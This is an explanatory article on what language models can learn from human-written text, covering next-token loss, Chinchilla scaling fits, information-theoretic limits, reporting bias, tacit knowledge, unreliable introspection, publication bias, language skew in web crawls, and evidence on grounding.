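# The limits of human-written training data: what text leaves out and how much of it there is

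## What do language models learn from human text?

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Developers give the models most of their abilities by training them to predict an enormous quantity of text that people wrote, such as web pages, books, forum threads, scientific papers and computer code. What a model learns this way about chemistry, grief or fixing a dripping tap therefore comes from what people have put into words. That text leaves things out, and there is a limited amount of it. How much either limit holds models back depends partly on how the prediction works.

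### Predicting one sentence

Models process text as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list. The list for OpenAI's *gpt oss*, a family of models that anyone can download, has 201,088 entries. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. *The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025) shows that "trumpet" is one token, while "flugelhorn" is split into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". In ordinary English, a token is about 0.8 of a word, though OpenAI's rule of thumb for customers is three-quarters. The text a developer trains a model on is called the corpus, and a modern corpus contains trillions of tokens.

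Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, goes through the corpus a piece at a time. The model starts with random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, often billions). For each piece, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and receives a penalty, which is larger the less probability it gave to the token the author wrote. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter to make that penalty slightly smaller, and training moves on to the next piece. The result is a base model.

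Take the sentence "She grabbed an umbrella." and suppose it splits into five tokens. The probabilities here are invented, though not unreasonable.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability the model gave it | Penalty: −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | She | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| She | grabbed | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| She grabbed | an | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| She grabbed an | umbrella | 0.10 | 2.30 |
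| She grabbed an umbrella | . | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The average of the last column, 3.28, is the loss. Raschka (2026) describes the same calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, taking the negative natural log of each probability and then averaging. A loss of 3.28 is equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens. If the model had given "umbrella" a probability of 0.2, the loss would have been 3.14. Real averages are lower than both figures because a model usually has pages of earlier text to use, and here it had none.

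A model could get a low loss on its training corpus by memorising it, so the number that matters is the held-out loss, or log-perplexity, which is the same average on text the model never trained on. OpenAI measures this loss on a fixed sample of its own codebase and has published results for 13 base models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyse those results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) got fresh text more simply, by taking news articles from a year after the release of the models he was testing.

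A language model with a low loss can also compress text well, because a token with probability p takes only about −log₂(p) bits to store. In Greene's results, the standard compression program gzip reduced the news articles from 8 bits per byte to 3.03. Using the predictions of a 0.6-billion-parameter model reduced them to 0.80, and using those of a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family reduced them to 0.60. The model figures exclude the size of the models themselves, which would matter a lot if the aim were to save disk space. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most other AI techniques in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large corpus.

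### Why this is imitation

Engineers can train a car to drive itself by recording a human driver and training a system to do what the driver did in each situation. This method, called behaviour cloning, is the simplest form of imitation learning. Next-token prediction also imitates an expert, who in this case is whoever wrote the text. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

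The loss measures how well the model predicts what people write, including their errors, and has no term for truth or quality. In the table above, it doesn't depend on whether she really grabbed an umbrella or whether that was a good idea. If 30 per cent of writers misspell "accommodate" in some context, the model with the lowest possible loss gives the misspelling a probability of 30 per cent there.

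After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the base model on example answers, which is still imitation, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and a score determines which to reinforce. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and the later stages let it access that knowledge. This is roughly right about where the facts come from, but researchers dispute how much new ability the later stages can add.

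### How much loss a fixed amount of text leaves

More text gives a lower loss, and the relationship is regular enough to write down. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They fitted the results with a formula that people now call the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they built with it:

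L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining. (No run got through its corpus even once, so every token was new to the model and this is as good as held-out loss.)
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. People's next words are partly unpredictable, and no amount of training changes that.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having too small a model. The constants A and a set how large it is and how fast it shrinks as N grows.
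- B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little text, with B and b doing the same job for D.

The original constants were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The corrected version is:

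L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With those values, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.081 from model size and 0.075 from data, for a total loss of 1.974. The two shortfalls are nearly equal because Chinchilla was designed to minimize loss for a fixed compute budget. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so under a fixed budget a bigger model means less text. The loss is lowest where a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b, and since the exponents a and b are almost the same, the two shortfalls are also almost the same at that point. In practice, this works out to about 20 tokens per parameter.

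Gopher, an earlier model with roughly the same compute budget, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. The formula gives it a loss of 2.000. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0.

The 20-to-1 rule minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Many developers deliberately overtrain, using far more than 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that for very large runs (10^26 operations or more) their fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Large models need a lot of text at any of these ratios. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with a trillion parameters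 would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion would need 216 trillion.

A developer with unlimited compute but only 15 trillion tokens could grow the model until A/N^a is negligible. The data term would stay at 2085.43/(15 trillion)^0.3658, or 0.032, so the loss could not go below about 1.849. With 300 trillion tokens, which is close to estimates of the whole stock of public human text, the data term is 0.011 and the floor is 1.828. Twenty times as much text therefore cuts the data term by two-thirds. Each halving of the data term takes between six and seven times as much text.

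These numbers are small, but by the same formula Chinchilla's loss is only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU (some of which may be due to a better training algorithm). Going from 15 to 300 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.021.

How far to trust the third decimal place is another matter. The largest run behind the formula used 500 billion tokens, so 300 trillion is an extrapolation by a factor of 600, and the answer moves a lot with the fit. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes yet another refit of the same data. Working out the data term for each version gives:

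| Fit | E | b | Data term at 15 trillion tokens | Data term at 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.285 | 0.072 | 0.031 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.366 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| The same, with five outlying runs put back | 1.89 | 0.452 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.905 | 0.459 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

The fits with a higher E have a lower data term. Runs of this size can't cleanly separate the loss due to too little text from the loss due to the natural unpredictability of language, so the fits attribute different amounts of loss to each. All four fits show some shortfall at any finite D because the formula guarantees one, whatever the data look like. The formula also assumes that every token is new, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, so it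 does not cover training on the same text again.

### What the text never carried

A model whose loss fell to E would predict text as well as anything could. It might still know very little about what the writers were thinking, because E measures only how well a model predicts text.

A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, makes this precise. Think of a chain in which a thought leads to a text and the text goes into training a model. The model has no contact with the thought except through the text. Then:

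I(thought; model) ≤ I(thought; text)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) state more generally that applying a function to data can preserve or reduce the data's mutual information with a quantity of interest, but cannot increase it.

In the umbrella example, suppose the writer knows why she took it. She either saw rain through the window or had heard a forecast, and the two are equally likely, so the reason amounts to one bit of information. If the writer uses "grabbed" nine times out of ten for the rain and "packed" nine times out of ten for the forecast, the verb carries 0.53 of a bit about the reason. An ideal reader then guesses the reason correctly 90 per cent of the time, and no model, however large, can do better from that sentence.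 If the writer uses "took" in both cases, the sentence carries no information about the reason, and any reader's guess has a 50 per cent chance of being right.

"Text" in the inequality must mean the whole corpus. If another page mentions that it was pouring that morning, that page counts and raises the limit. The theorem therefore proves that a limit exists but not how high it is. That depends on how much of human thinking leaves a trace somewhere in trillions of tokens, which is an empirical question.

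The inequality also doesn't guarantee that a model will reach the ceiling. Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message. Unlimited computation could decode it, so the encrypted version has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the original. Decrypting the message therefore adds no mutual information, but a reader with ordinary computing resources can't use the message until it is decrypted. Xu and colleagues therefore define "usable" information relative to what a given reader can compute, and processing can increase it.

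In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect in a language model. They took rows of 32 binary cells, updated each row four times by a simple fixed rule, and trained a model to predict the result with some of the starting cells hidden. The model learned to make the best possible predictions, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Working back to a hidden cause can take a lot of computation even when all the evidence is available.

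In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, presenting the same information in two orders. One version gave the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the position first. The second order was harder to predict, and by their measure the models extracted more structure from it. What a model learns from a corpus depends on its computing power and on how the material is arranged, and the data processing inequality doesn't account for either. The inequality also allows a model to work out consequences that no author had noticed, just as a mathematician can prove a new theorem from old axioms.

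### Lossy, indirect, finite

Human text leaves out a great deal that people think, notice and know. It describes the world in words rather than showing it, and there is only a finite amount of it.

Any of these limits can occur without the others, though each means that a model gets less than one might want. Someone could write down every thought she had while eating a quince, and a reader who had never tasted one would still have only words. A silent film of a carpenter has the opposite problem, since it shows the wood and his hands directly but not why he chose that joint.

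Human text is finite and leaves things out, but the scaling law accounts only for its finite size, through the term B/D^b, where D is the amount of training data. With an infinite corpus, that term would be zero, but a model still could not learn what the text omitted. For example, if every writer said that a woman took her umbrella and never mentioned the weather, a model could not learn from any amount of that text why she wanted it.

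## What do people leave out when they write?

Real omissions are rarely as complete as the missing weather in the umbrella example. People seldom write that they breathed today, but somebody has, and a corpus of trillions of tokens will contain many such sentences. A larger corpus gives a model more examples of what people usually leave out, but only if somebody has written it down.

### The obvious goes unsaid

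How often people write about something can differ greatly from how often it happens, a gap that Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call reporting bias. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, they used word counts from about a trillion words of web text, which Google had collected around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times, although people breathe about 20,000 times a day and most never murder anyone. "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by 15 to 1. Writers referred to somebody's eyes 18.5 million times and to somebody's spleen 47,216 times, although nearly everyone has a spleen.

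They also give figures for crashes in the United States in 2006, which make it possible to work out the number of mentions per event:

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is only a rough guide, since people on the web also write about crashes in other years and countries, but by this measure a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as much attention as a car crash. Someone who judged danger by counting words would think motorcycles are safer than planes, though motorcycles crash about 650 times as often per mile.

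Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers try to be as informative as the situation requires and no more, so they skip whatever they expect the listener to know. Someone who says he bought a book doesn't add that he paid for it and then owned it. People also prefer to write about what interests them, such as murder rather than breathing. Cyc, a long-running project to enter common sense into a computer by hand, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people it had entries for from that period were famous.

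Collecting more web text of the same kind would not correct this skew. Fifteen times as much text would contain about fifteen times as many mentions of both murders and breaths, so the ratio would still be four to one. But the number of cases of "was on time" would rise from 23,997 to about 360,000, which is plenty to learn from if a model has some way of allowing for the skew.

Text contains clues to what its writers leave out. "Both my legs hurt" takes for granted that a person has two legs. In "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", the "but" shows that the writer expected it to break. "The tree had no branches" is worth writing only because trees usually have them. Gordon and Van Durme proposed searching for constructions like these. Even without such a search, training on next-token prediction encourages a model to use these clues, since knowing that dropped glasses tend to break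 makes that "but" easier to predict.

Early language models only partly corrected for what text leaves out. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models could generalise well enough to judge common but seldom mentioned things better than the raw text did. But the same models overestimated very rare things, which made the bias worse. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowd workers how often each of 521 familiar objects comes in each of 11 colours. They compared the answers with the predictions of models such as GPT-2 and with Google's corpus of books, in which "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

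As one would expect from Grice, writers named a colour less often when referring to objects with one typical colour, such as carrots (5.6 per cent of references), than to things like shirts and cars that come in any colour (20 per cent). The models' predictions were closer to the colours in the text than to the colours people reported. For objects with one typical colour, GPT-2's top choice was right about 40 per cent of the time.

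GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and any chatbot today correctly says that bananas are yellow. For simple facts about common objects, Gordon and Van Durme's worry that reporting bias might limit what machines can learn from text now looks too pessimistic.

The best recent evidence on the other side comes from picture captions. A person at a match writes "at the game today!" rather than how many people are standing behind the field. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated how often four kinds of information appear in the captions of LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. About 1.7 per cent of captions gave a count of something visible, 0.2 per cent placed the scene before or after some event, 0.1 per cent gave the position of one thing relative to another, and 0.1 per cent mentioned something that wasn't there.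 By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2 per cent.

Kamath and colleagues then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, which differed in size and amount of training data. Extra compute did not improve results on questions about position or time. It improved counting slowly, and the error rate on negation stayed around 87 per cent. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered scores on three of the four tests, so it doesn't seem that only English speakers leave these details out.

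Asking people for the missing information worked much better. Kamath and colleagues gave paid annotators 100 photographs and varied the instructions. Under the instructions used for COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, 2 captions in 100 contained a negation and 2 included a reference to before or after. When the researchers asked for those things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44.

The paper's title claims more than its experiments show. If 0.1 per cent of two billion captions describe positions, that is still two million captions, and a method that learned more from each might need no others. Some researchers blame OpenCLIP's training task, which a model may be able to do without attending to such details. On questions about position, the largest OpenCLIP scored 28.4 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Qwen2-VL, a different kind of model with only 7 billion parameters, scored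 98.3. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6 on position and 97.0 on time, but only 64.7 on negation. Neither Qwen2-VL's developer nor OpenAI discloses the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from captions written to include these details. All these models are at least about two years old.

### Some knowledge resists words

The annotators could answer when asked, but Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, was interested in cases where asking doesn't help. He summarized them by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a person can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how in a way that would let a stranger do it. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge.

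In the 1970s and 1980s, specialists' difficulty in putting their knowledge into words became a practical problem for companies. Expert systems were programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement by applying hand-written rules, such as "if the patient has this symptom and that test result, suspect this infection", and somebody had to get those rules from the specialist. Doctors and engineers could decide case after case correctly and still have trouble stating the rules they followed, and the rules they offered often failed on new cases. Researchers came to call the difficulty of collecting enough knowledge for a machine the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". By 2013, according to Gordon and Van Durme, the usual way around it was to extract knowledge from text.

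Text contains the results of some tacit skills, even though people can't put the skills themselves into words. English speakers write "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", but few of them could state the rule for ordering adjectives. An expert system would have needed the rule, while a language model needs only examples, because it learns by imitating what people write and not by following their explanations. Similarly, a chess master's feel for a position influences every move she makes, and published game records contain those moves.

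How much a model can learn about a skill from text depends a lot on whether people exercise that skill in writing. Editing, arguing, programming and consoling someone by letter all leave their results in the corpus. A plasterer leaves his results on a wall, and if he describes the work, he might write "keep going until it feels right". A thousand plasterers writing the same thing would add very little. The missing knowledge for skills like his is almost entirely absent from text, so a model would need another source, such as video or practice.

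### People misreport their own reasoning

Missing tacit knowledge tends to be noticeable because the expert gets stuck when asked to explain it. The problem is harder to notice when people explain themselves fluently but incorrectly.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

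In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to influence a later task, in which the students named, for example, a detergent. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the rate of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when asked for their reasons. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

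Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had shown some people a useless hint first, and all of them credited that one. One participant, a psychology professor, reported that the solution had come with imagery of monkeys swinging from trees.

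Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked why they did something work out what would plausibly cause someone to act that way, rather than recalling their own thinking. The best evidence for this is that outsiders who had only read descriptions of the experiments made much the same mistakes as the participants.

The web is full of people explaining why they bought a car, left a job or stopped believing in something. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, these explanations show what people consider a plausible reason more reliably than they show what moved the writer. Collecting more explanations won't fix that if all the writers make the same mistake. Experiments can uncover the real influence, and their published results are in the corpus too, but they cover very few of the decisions that people write about.

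The evidence has some weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they thought people would be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They also concede that someone who named a different cause may have been right that it mattered more. In the detergent experiment, if 20 per cent gave the expected answer and 10 per cent would have done so anyway, then "my mother uses it" could be true for half of that 20 per cent. They asked for reasons seconds or minutes after the event, which leaves open whether people could report their reasons more accurately during it.

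The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people who say whatever is passing through their minds while they work are reporting the current contents of short-term memory, and that such reports can be reliable. People who explain themselves afterwards have to reconstruct what they were thinking, and they fill the gaps with guesses. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats the dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. On this point, though, the two sides are not so far apart. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that their studies could not show that people are never accurate, and mentioned that they had not tried catching people in the middle of a task. Accounts given after a task do contain a good deal of forgetting and invention.

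Thinking aloud can't capture steps that never reach consciousness. For example, most people asked for their mother's maiden name recall it without noticing how. Any text that relies on introspection leaves these steps out. People could write down their conscious steps, and a few psychologists' transcripts do contain them, but most people who describe how they solved a problem do so afterward. Records of conscious steps are therefore rare, though someone could collect more of them.

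### The finished text hides the search

Even writers who remember every step usually leave most of them out. A published proof goes from assumptions to conclusion and omits, for example, three weeks spent on an approach that failed. We know how the mathematician Henri Poincaré reached a key idea about a class of functions because he described it separately from the published mathematics. He recalled that the idea came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, and that nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have prepared him for it.

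Some of the search does get written down. Programmers keep histories of their changes, Wikipedia stores old versions of its articles, and people post their failed attempts on forums, hoping someone will spot the mistake. There is little of this text compared with finished work, but a developer can look for more. Some researchers instead try to have models reconstruct the missing reasoning.

It is possible to measure how often scientific results go unwritten. TESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments for social scientists whose proposals have passed peer review, and keeps an archive of every experiment. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed up 221 experiments from this archive, conducted between 2002 and 2012, and contacted the researchers when they could not find a paper.

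| Result | Share of the 221 experiments | Proportion published |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support for the hypotheses | 41% | about 60% |
| Mixed | 37% | about 50% |
| Null (little or no support) | 22% | 20% |

Franco and colleagues found that researchers never wrote up about 32 of the 49 experiments with null results (65 per cent). Among the experiments that were written up, there was no significant relationship between the result and publication. Most of the filtering therefore happened before any journal saw a manuscript, though the researchers may have been right about what journals wanted. Of the 26 who explained by email why they had not written up a null result, 15 thought it had no chance of publication. Two of the 26 later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

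As a result, null findings made up 22 per cent of the experiments but less than 10 per cent of the published articles. A student or language model that learned social science from the articles would overestimate how often such hypotheses are supported. The gap may well be wider in other research, because these researchers had won competitive grants and so had more reason than most to publish. A developer who licensed every journal would still not have the 32 missing write-ups.

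### Few people write, and they are not typical

So far the losses have been between a writer's head and the page. Many people don't write anything that ends up in a corpus.

Developers get much of their pretraining text from the Common Crawl Foundation, a non-profit that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that 40.6 per cent of the pages in the foundation's July 2026 crawl were mainly in English, 1.3 per cent in Turkish, 0.7 per cent in Persian and 0.65 per cent in Arabic. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) gives estimates from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that put English at 25.9 per cent of internet users and Arabic at 5.2 per cent. English therefore has about twelve times as many pages per user in the crawl as Arabic. Turkish has twice as many pages as Arabic, though it has far fewer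 speakers.

The crawler is partly to blame, and Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. But W3Techs, which surveys websites and doesn't depend on the crawl, also finds Arabic on only 0.6 per cent of sites. Most of the shortfall is probably on the open web itself. (Neither count includes what people write in private messages, which may be a great deal.)

Publishers have a lot of influence where there are few of them, and some are governments. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measures how much of FineWeb-2, a large collection of web text in languages other than English, comes from state media. The share is 5.3 per cent for Arabic but only 0.2 per cent for Chinese, because there is so much other Chinese text. In several languages with little text online, the outlets of one or a few states supply between 5 and 18 per cent.

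*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of one of OpenAI's GPT models with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The questions came from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, trust, family, politics and similar subjects, and the model was sampled 1,000 times on each. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, people in more distant nations tended to give answers less like the model's (a correlation of −0.70).

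The pattern extended beyond opinions to how GPT grouped things. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in rich Western countries tend to pair hair with beard, because they belong to the same category. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. On a set of such questions, GPT's answers were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

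Atari and colleagues think the training data is the most likely cause. People outside rich Western countries are less likely to be literate, use the internet or publish where AI companies can easily collect the text. The similarity to GPT also rose with the share of a country's people who are online (a correlation of 0.69), but it was more strongly correlated with wealth (0.85), and richer countries tend to have more people online. The experiment can't separate the effect of the training data from that of later training, in which a company rewards the answers it prefers. It also mostly tested how the model answers by default. A model could be trained on plenty of text about Ethiopia and still answer like an American unless told otherwise. But when Atari and colleagues asked GPT how an average person might describe themselves, it favoured the personal traits that Westerners tend to list over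 family and social roles.

Collecting more text, such as unscanned Amharic books and Arabic sites that the crawler has missed, would help with some of this. It would not help with people who never wrote anything, who in 1900 included most of the world's adults. Their thoughts are in the corpus only if somebody else recorded them. The World Values Survey records the views of people alive now, mainly by interviewing them at home, so someone who has never posted online can still contribute a few hundred answers to questions that a researcher chose.

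## Can a model learn about the physical world from words alone?

Text can convey a person's opinion of the government with little loss, but it is harder to convey the weight of a full bucket to a reader who has never lifted anything. Grounding is the connection between a word and the things, perceptions or actions it refers to, and researchers disagree about how much a model can learn without it.

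### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker wants to communicate with it, and understanding as working out i from e. What a speaker wants to communicate usually concerns something outside language, such as a window they would like open, but a corpus contains only the expressions.

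In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, but B often answered messages like this with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A. She has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the same plea, it produced "You're not going to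 get away with this!"

This has held up poorly as a prediction about behaviour, since any current chatbot gives sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks. The octopus also had a harder job than a language model, because it overheard only two people, while a training corpus includes survival manuals, physics textbooks and accounts of bear attacks. But even a good answer can't refute the claim that a model trained on text doesn't understand what it writes, because Bender and Koller define understanding as linking text to something outside it.

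Another of their examples is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. They argue that it could not learn what the programs do. But real repositories contain many tests that state an input and the output the programmer expects, which are some of the pairs the example rules out.

*Experience Grounds Language* (2020), by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, made a more practical argument, based on five widening sources of experience: a small collection of text, the whole written web, perception, physical action and social life. Language research was already using the written web, and the paper argued that it would need the last three as well. Whether it does depends on how much of what people see and do can be recovered from web text.

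### What the relations between words carry

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared learning meaning from words alone to learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more words you don't know. The usual reply is that much of the pattern in how people use words together comes from the world. For example, people mention Lyon together with Geneva more often than with Lima because Geneva is closer. In *Language writ large*, Harnad suggests that constraints inherent in language at scale may explain some of the coherence of chatbots, though he still holds that their words aren't grounded in the things they refer to.

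In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested this with colour words. They compared the distances between the words in text-trained models' internal representations with the distances between the colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look. The two sets of distances agreed better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Paik and colleagues found that models from about the same time often misidentified the colours of particular objects, so a model can place orange near red and still get the colour of carrots wrong.

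In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether Llama 2 models encode where places are. They gave the models the names of tens of thousands of places and recorded the models' internal activity as lists of numbers. They used most of the places to fit a linear formula that predicts latitude and longitude from those numbers, then tested it on the rest. With the largest model, the formula explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the locations of places worldwide, but it did much worse for places within New York City. The same method also predicted roughly when historical figures died.

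Some of this may come from reading coordinates, which Wikipedia prints for many towns. Fitting the formula also required real coordinates, so something outside the model had to line up its map with the Earth. But that is a much smaller job than drawing the map. An octopus with a map this good would need to see only a few real places to work out roughly where the others were.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as text models and image models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, because it is the same world. They tested it on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly, then the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to the picture's own caption, and counted the matches. Better language models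 scored higher. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues ran the test on one typical pair of models and got a score of 0.135, or an average of 1.35 matches out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 matches out of ten.

Models agree more easily when the collection is small. If a collection contains only two cars, both models will match them with each other. If it contains thousands, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks one of the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, the agreement score between vision and language models fell to 0.008, although pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement held steady only when they counted the nearest one per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten pictures. More detailed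 captions improved agreement only up to a length of somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

They also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, higher reasoning scores no longer come with closer agreement with vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) attributes this to the captions. When it used detailed captions written by people, agreement with a vision model rose with exam scores across 21 language models (correlation 0.66). The best pairs had agreement scores above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But this test again used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so it can't settle whether the agreement extends to fine detail. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) had concluded that the shared structure does reflect subtle distinctions.

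Some of the similarity between models may come from their similar designs rather than from anything they learned about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another, using a different measure, and found that untrained ones with random parameters were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612).

On balance, text and image models share broad categories but arrange the contents of those categories differently. This finding is weaker than the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that language models lack the details, since two models can hold the same information and organize it differently.

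### Smell, touch and movement

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* treats whether grounding is needed as an open question and suggests looking for differences where grounding should matter most. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of this kind and covers about 4,442 words.

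The human ratings came from two existing surveys. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant or concrete they are and how early in life people learn them. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience each concept through six senses (the sixth is sensation inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body, including the hands, feet and mouth. For "ladder", a person would give one number for sight, another for smell, another for the feet and so on. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini for the same ratings. Comparing the ratings shows whether a model's answers match people's on single qualities and whether it groups concepts as they do.

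The models were most like people on qualities that don't depend on the senses or movement, less like them on sensory qualities, and least like them on movement. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, names emotion and ease of mental visualisation among the things that language alone seems able to teach.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, and their ratings were closer to people's on qualities related to vision. GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and neither OpenAI nor Google publishes enough to isolate the effect of the images. Still, a generally better model should have improved on all the qualities, so the concentration of the improvement in visual ones suggests that the images helped. The earlier version of the paper also says that adding more senses may not bring steady gains, and that access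 to some of them might be enough.

Models may also have learned more than their ratings show. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, later research found that fine-tuning a model on some of the Lancaster ratings brought its other sensory and motor ratings much closer to people's. Ratings are a kind of text, so a modest amount of text collected for this purpose produced an improvement that trillions of words collected for other reasons had not.

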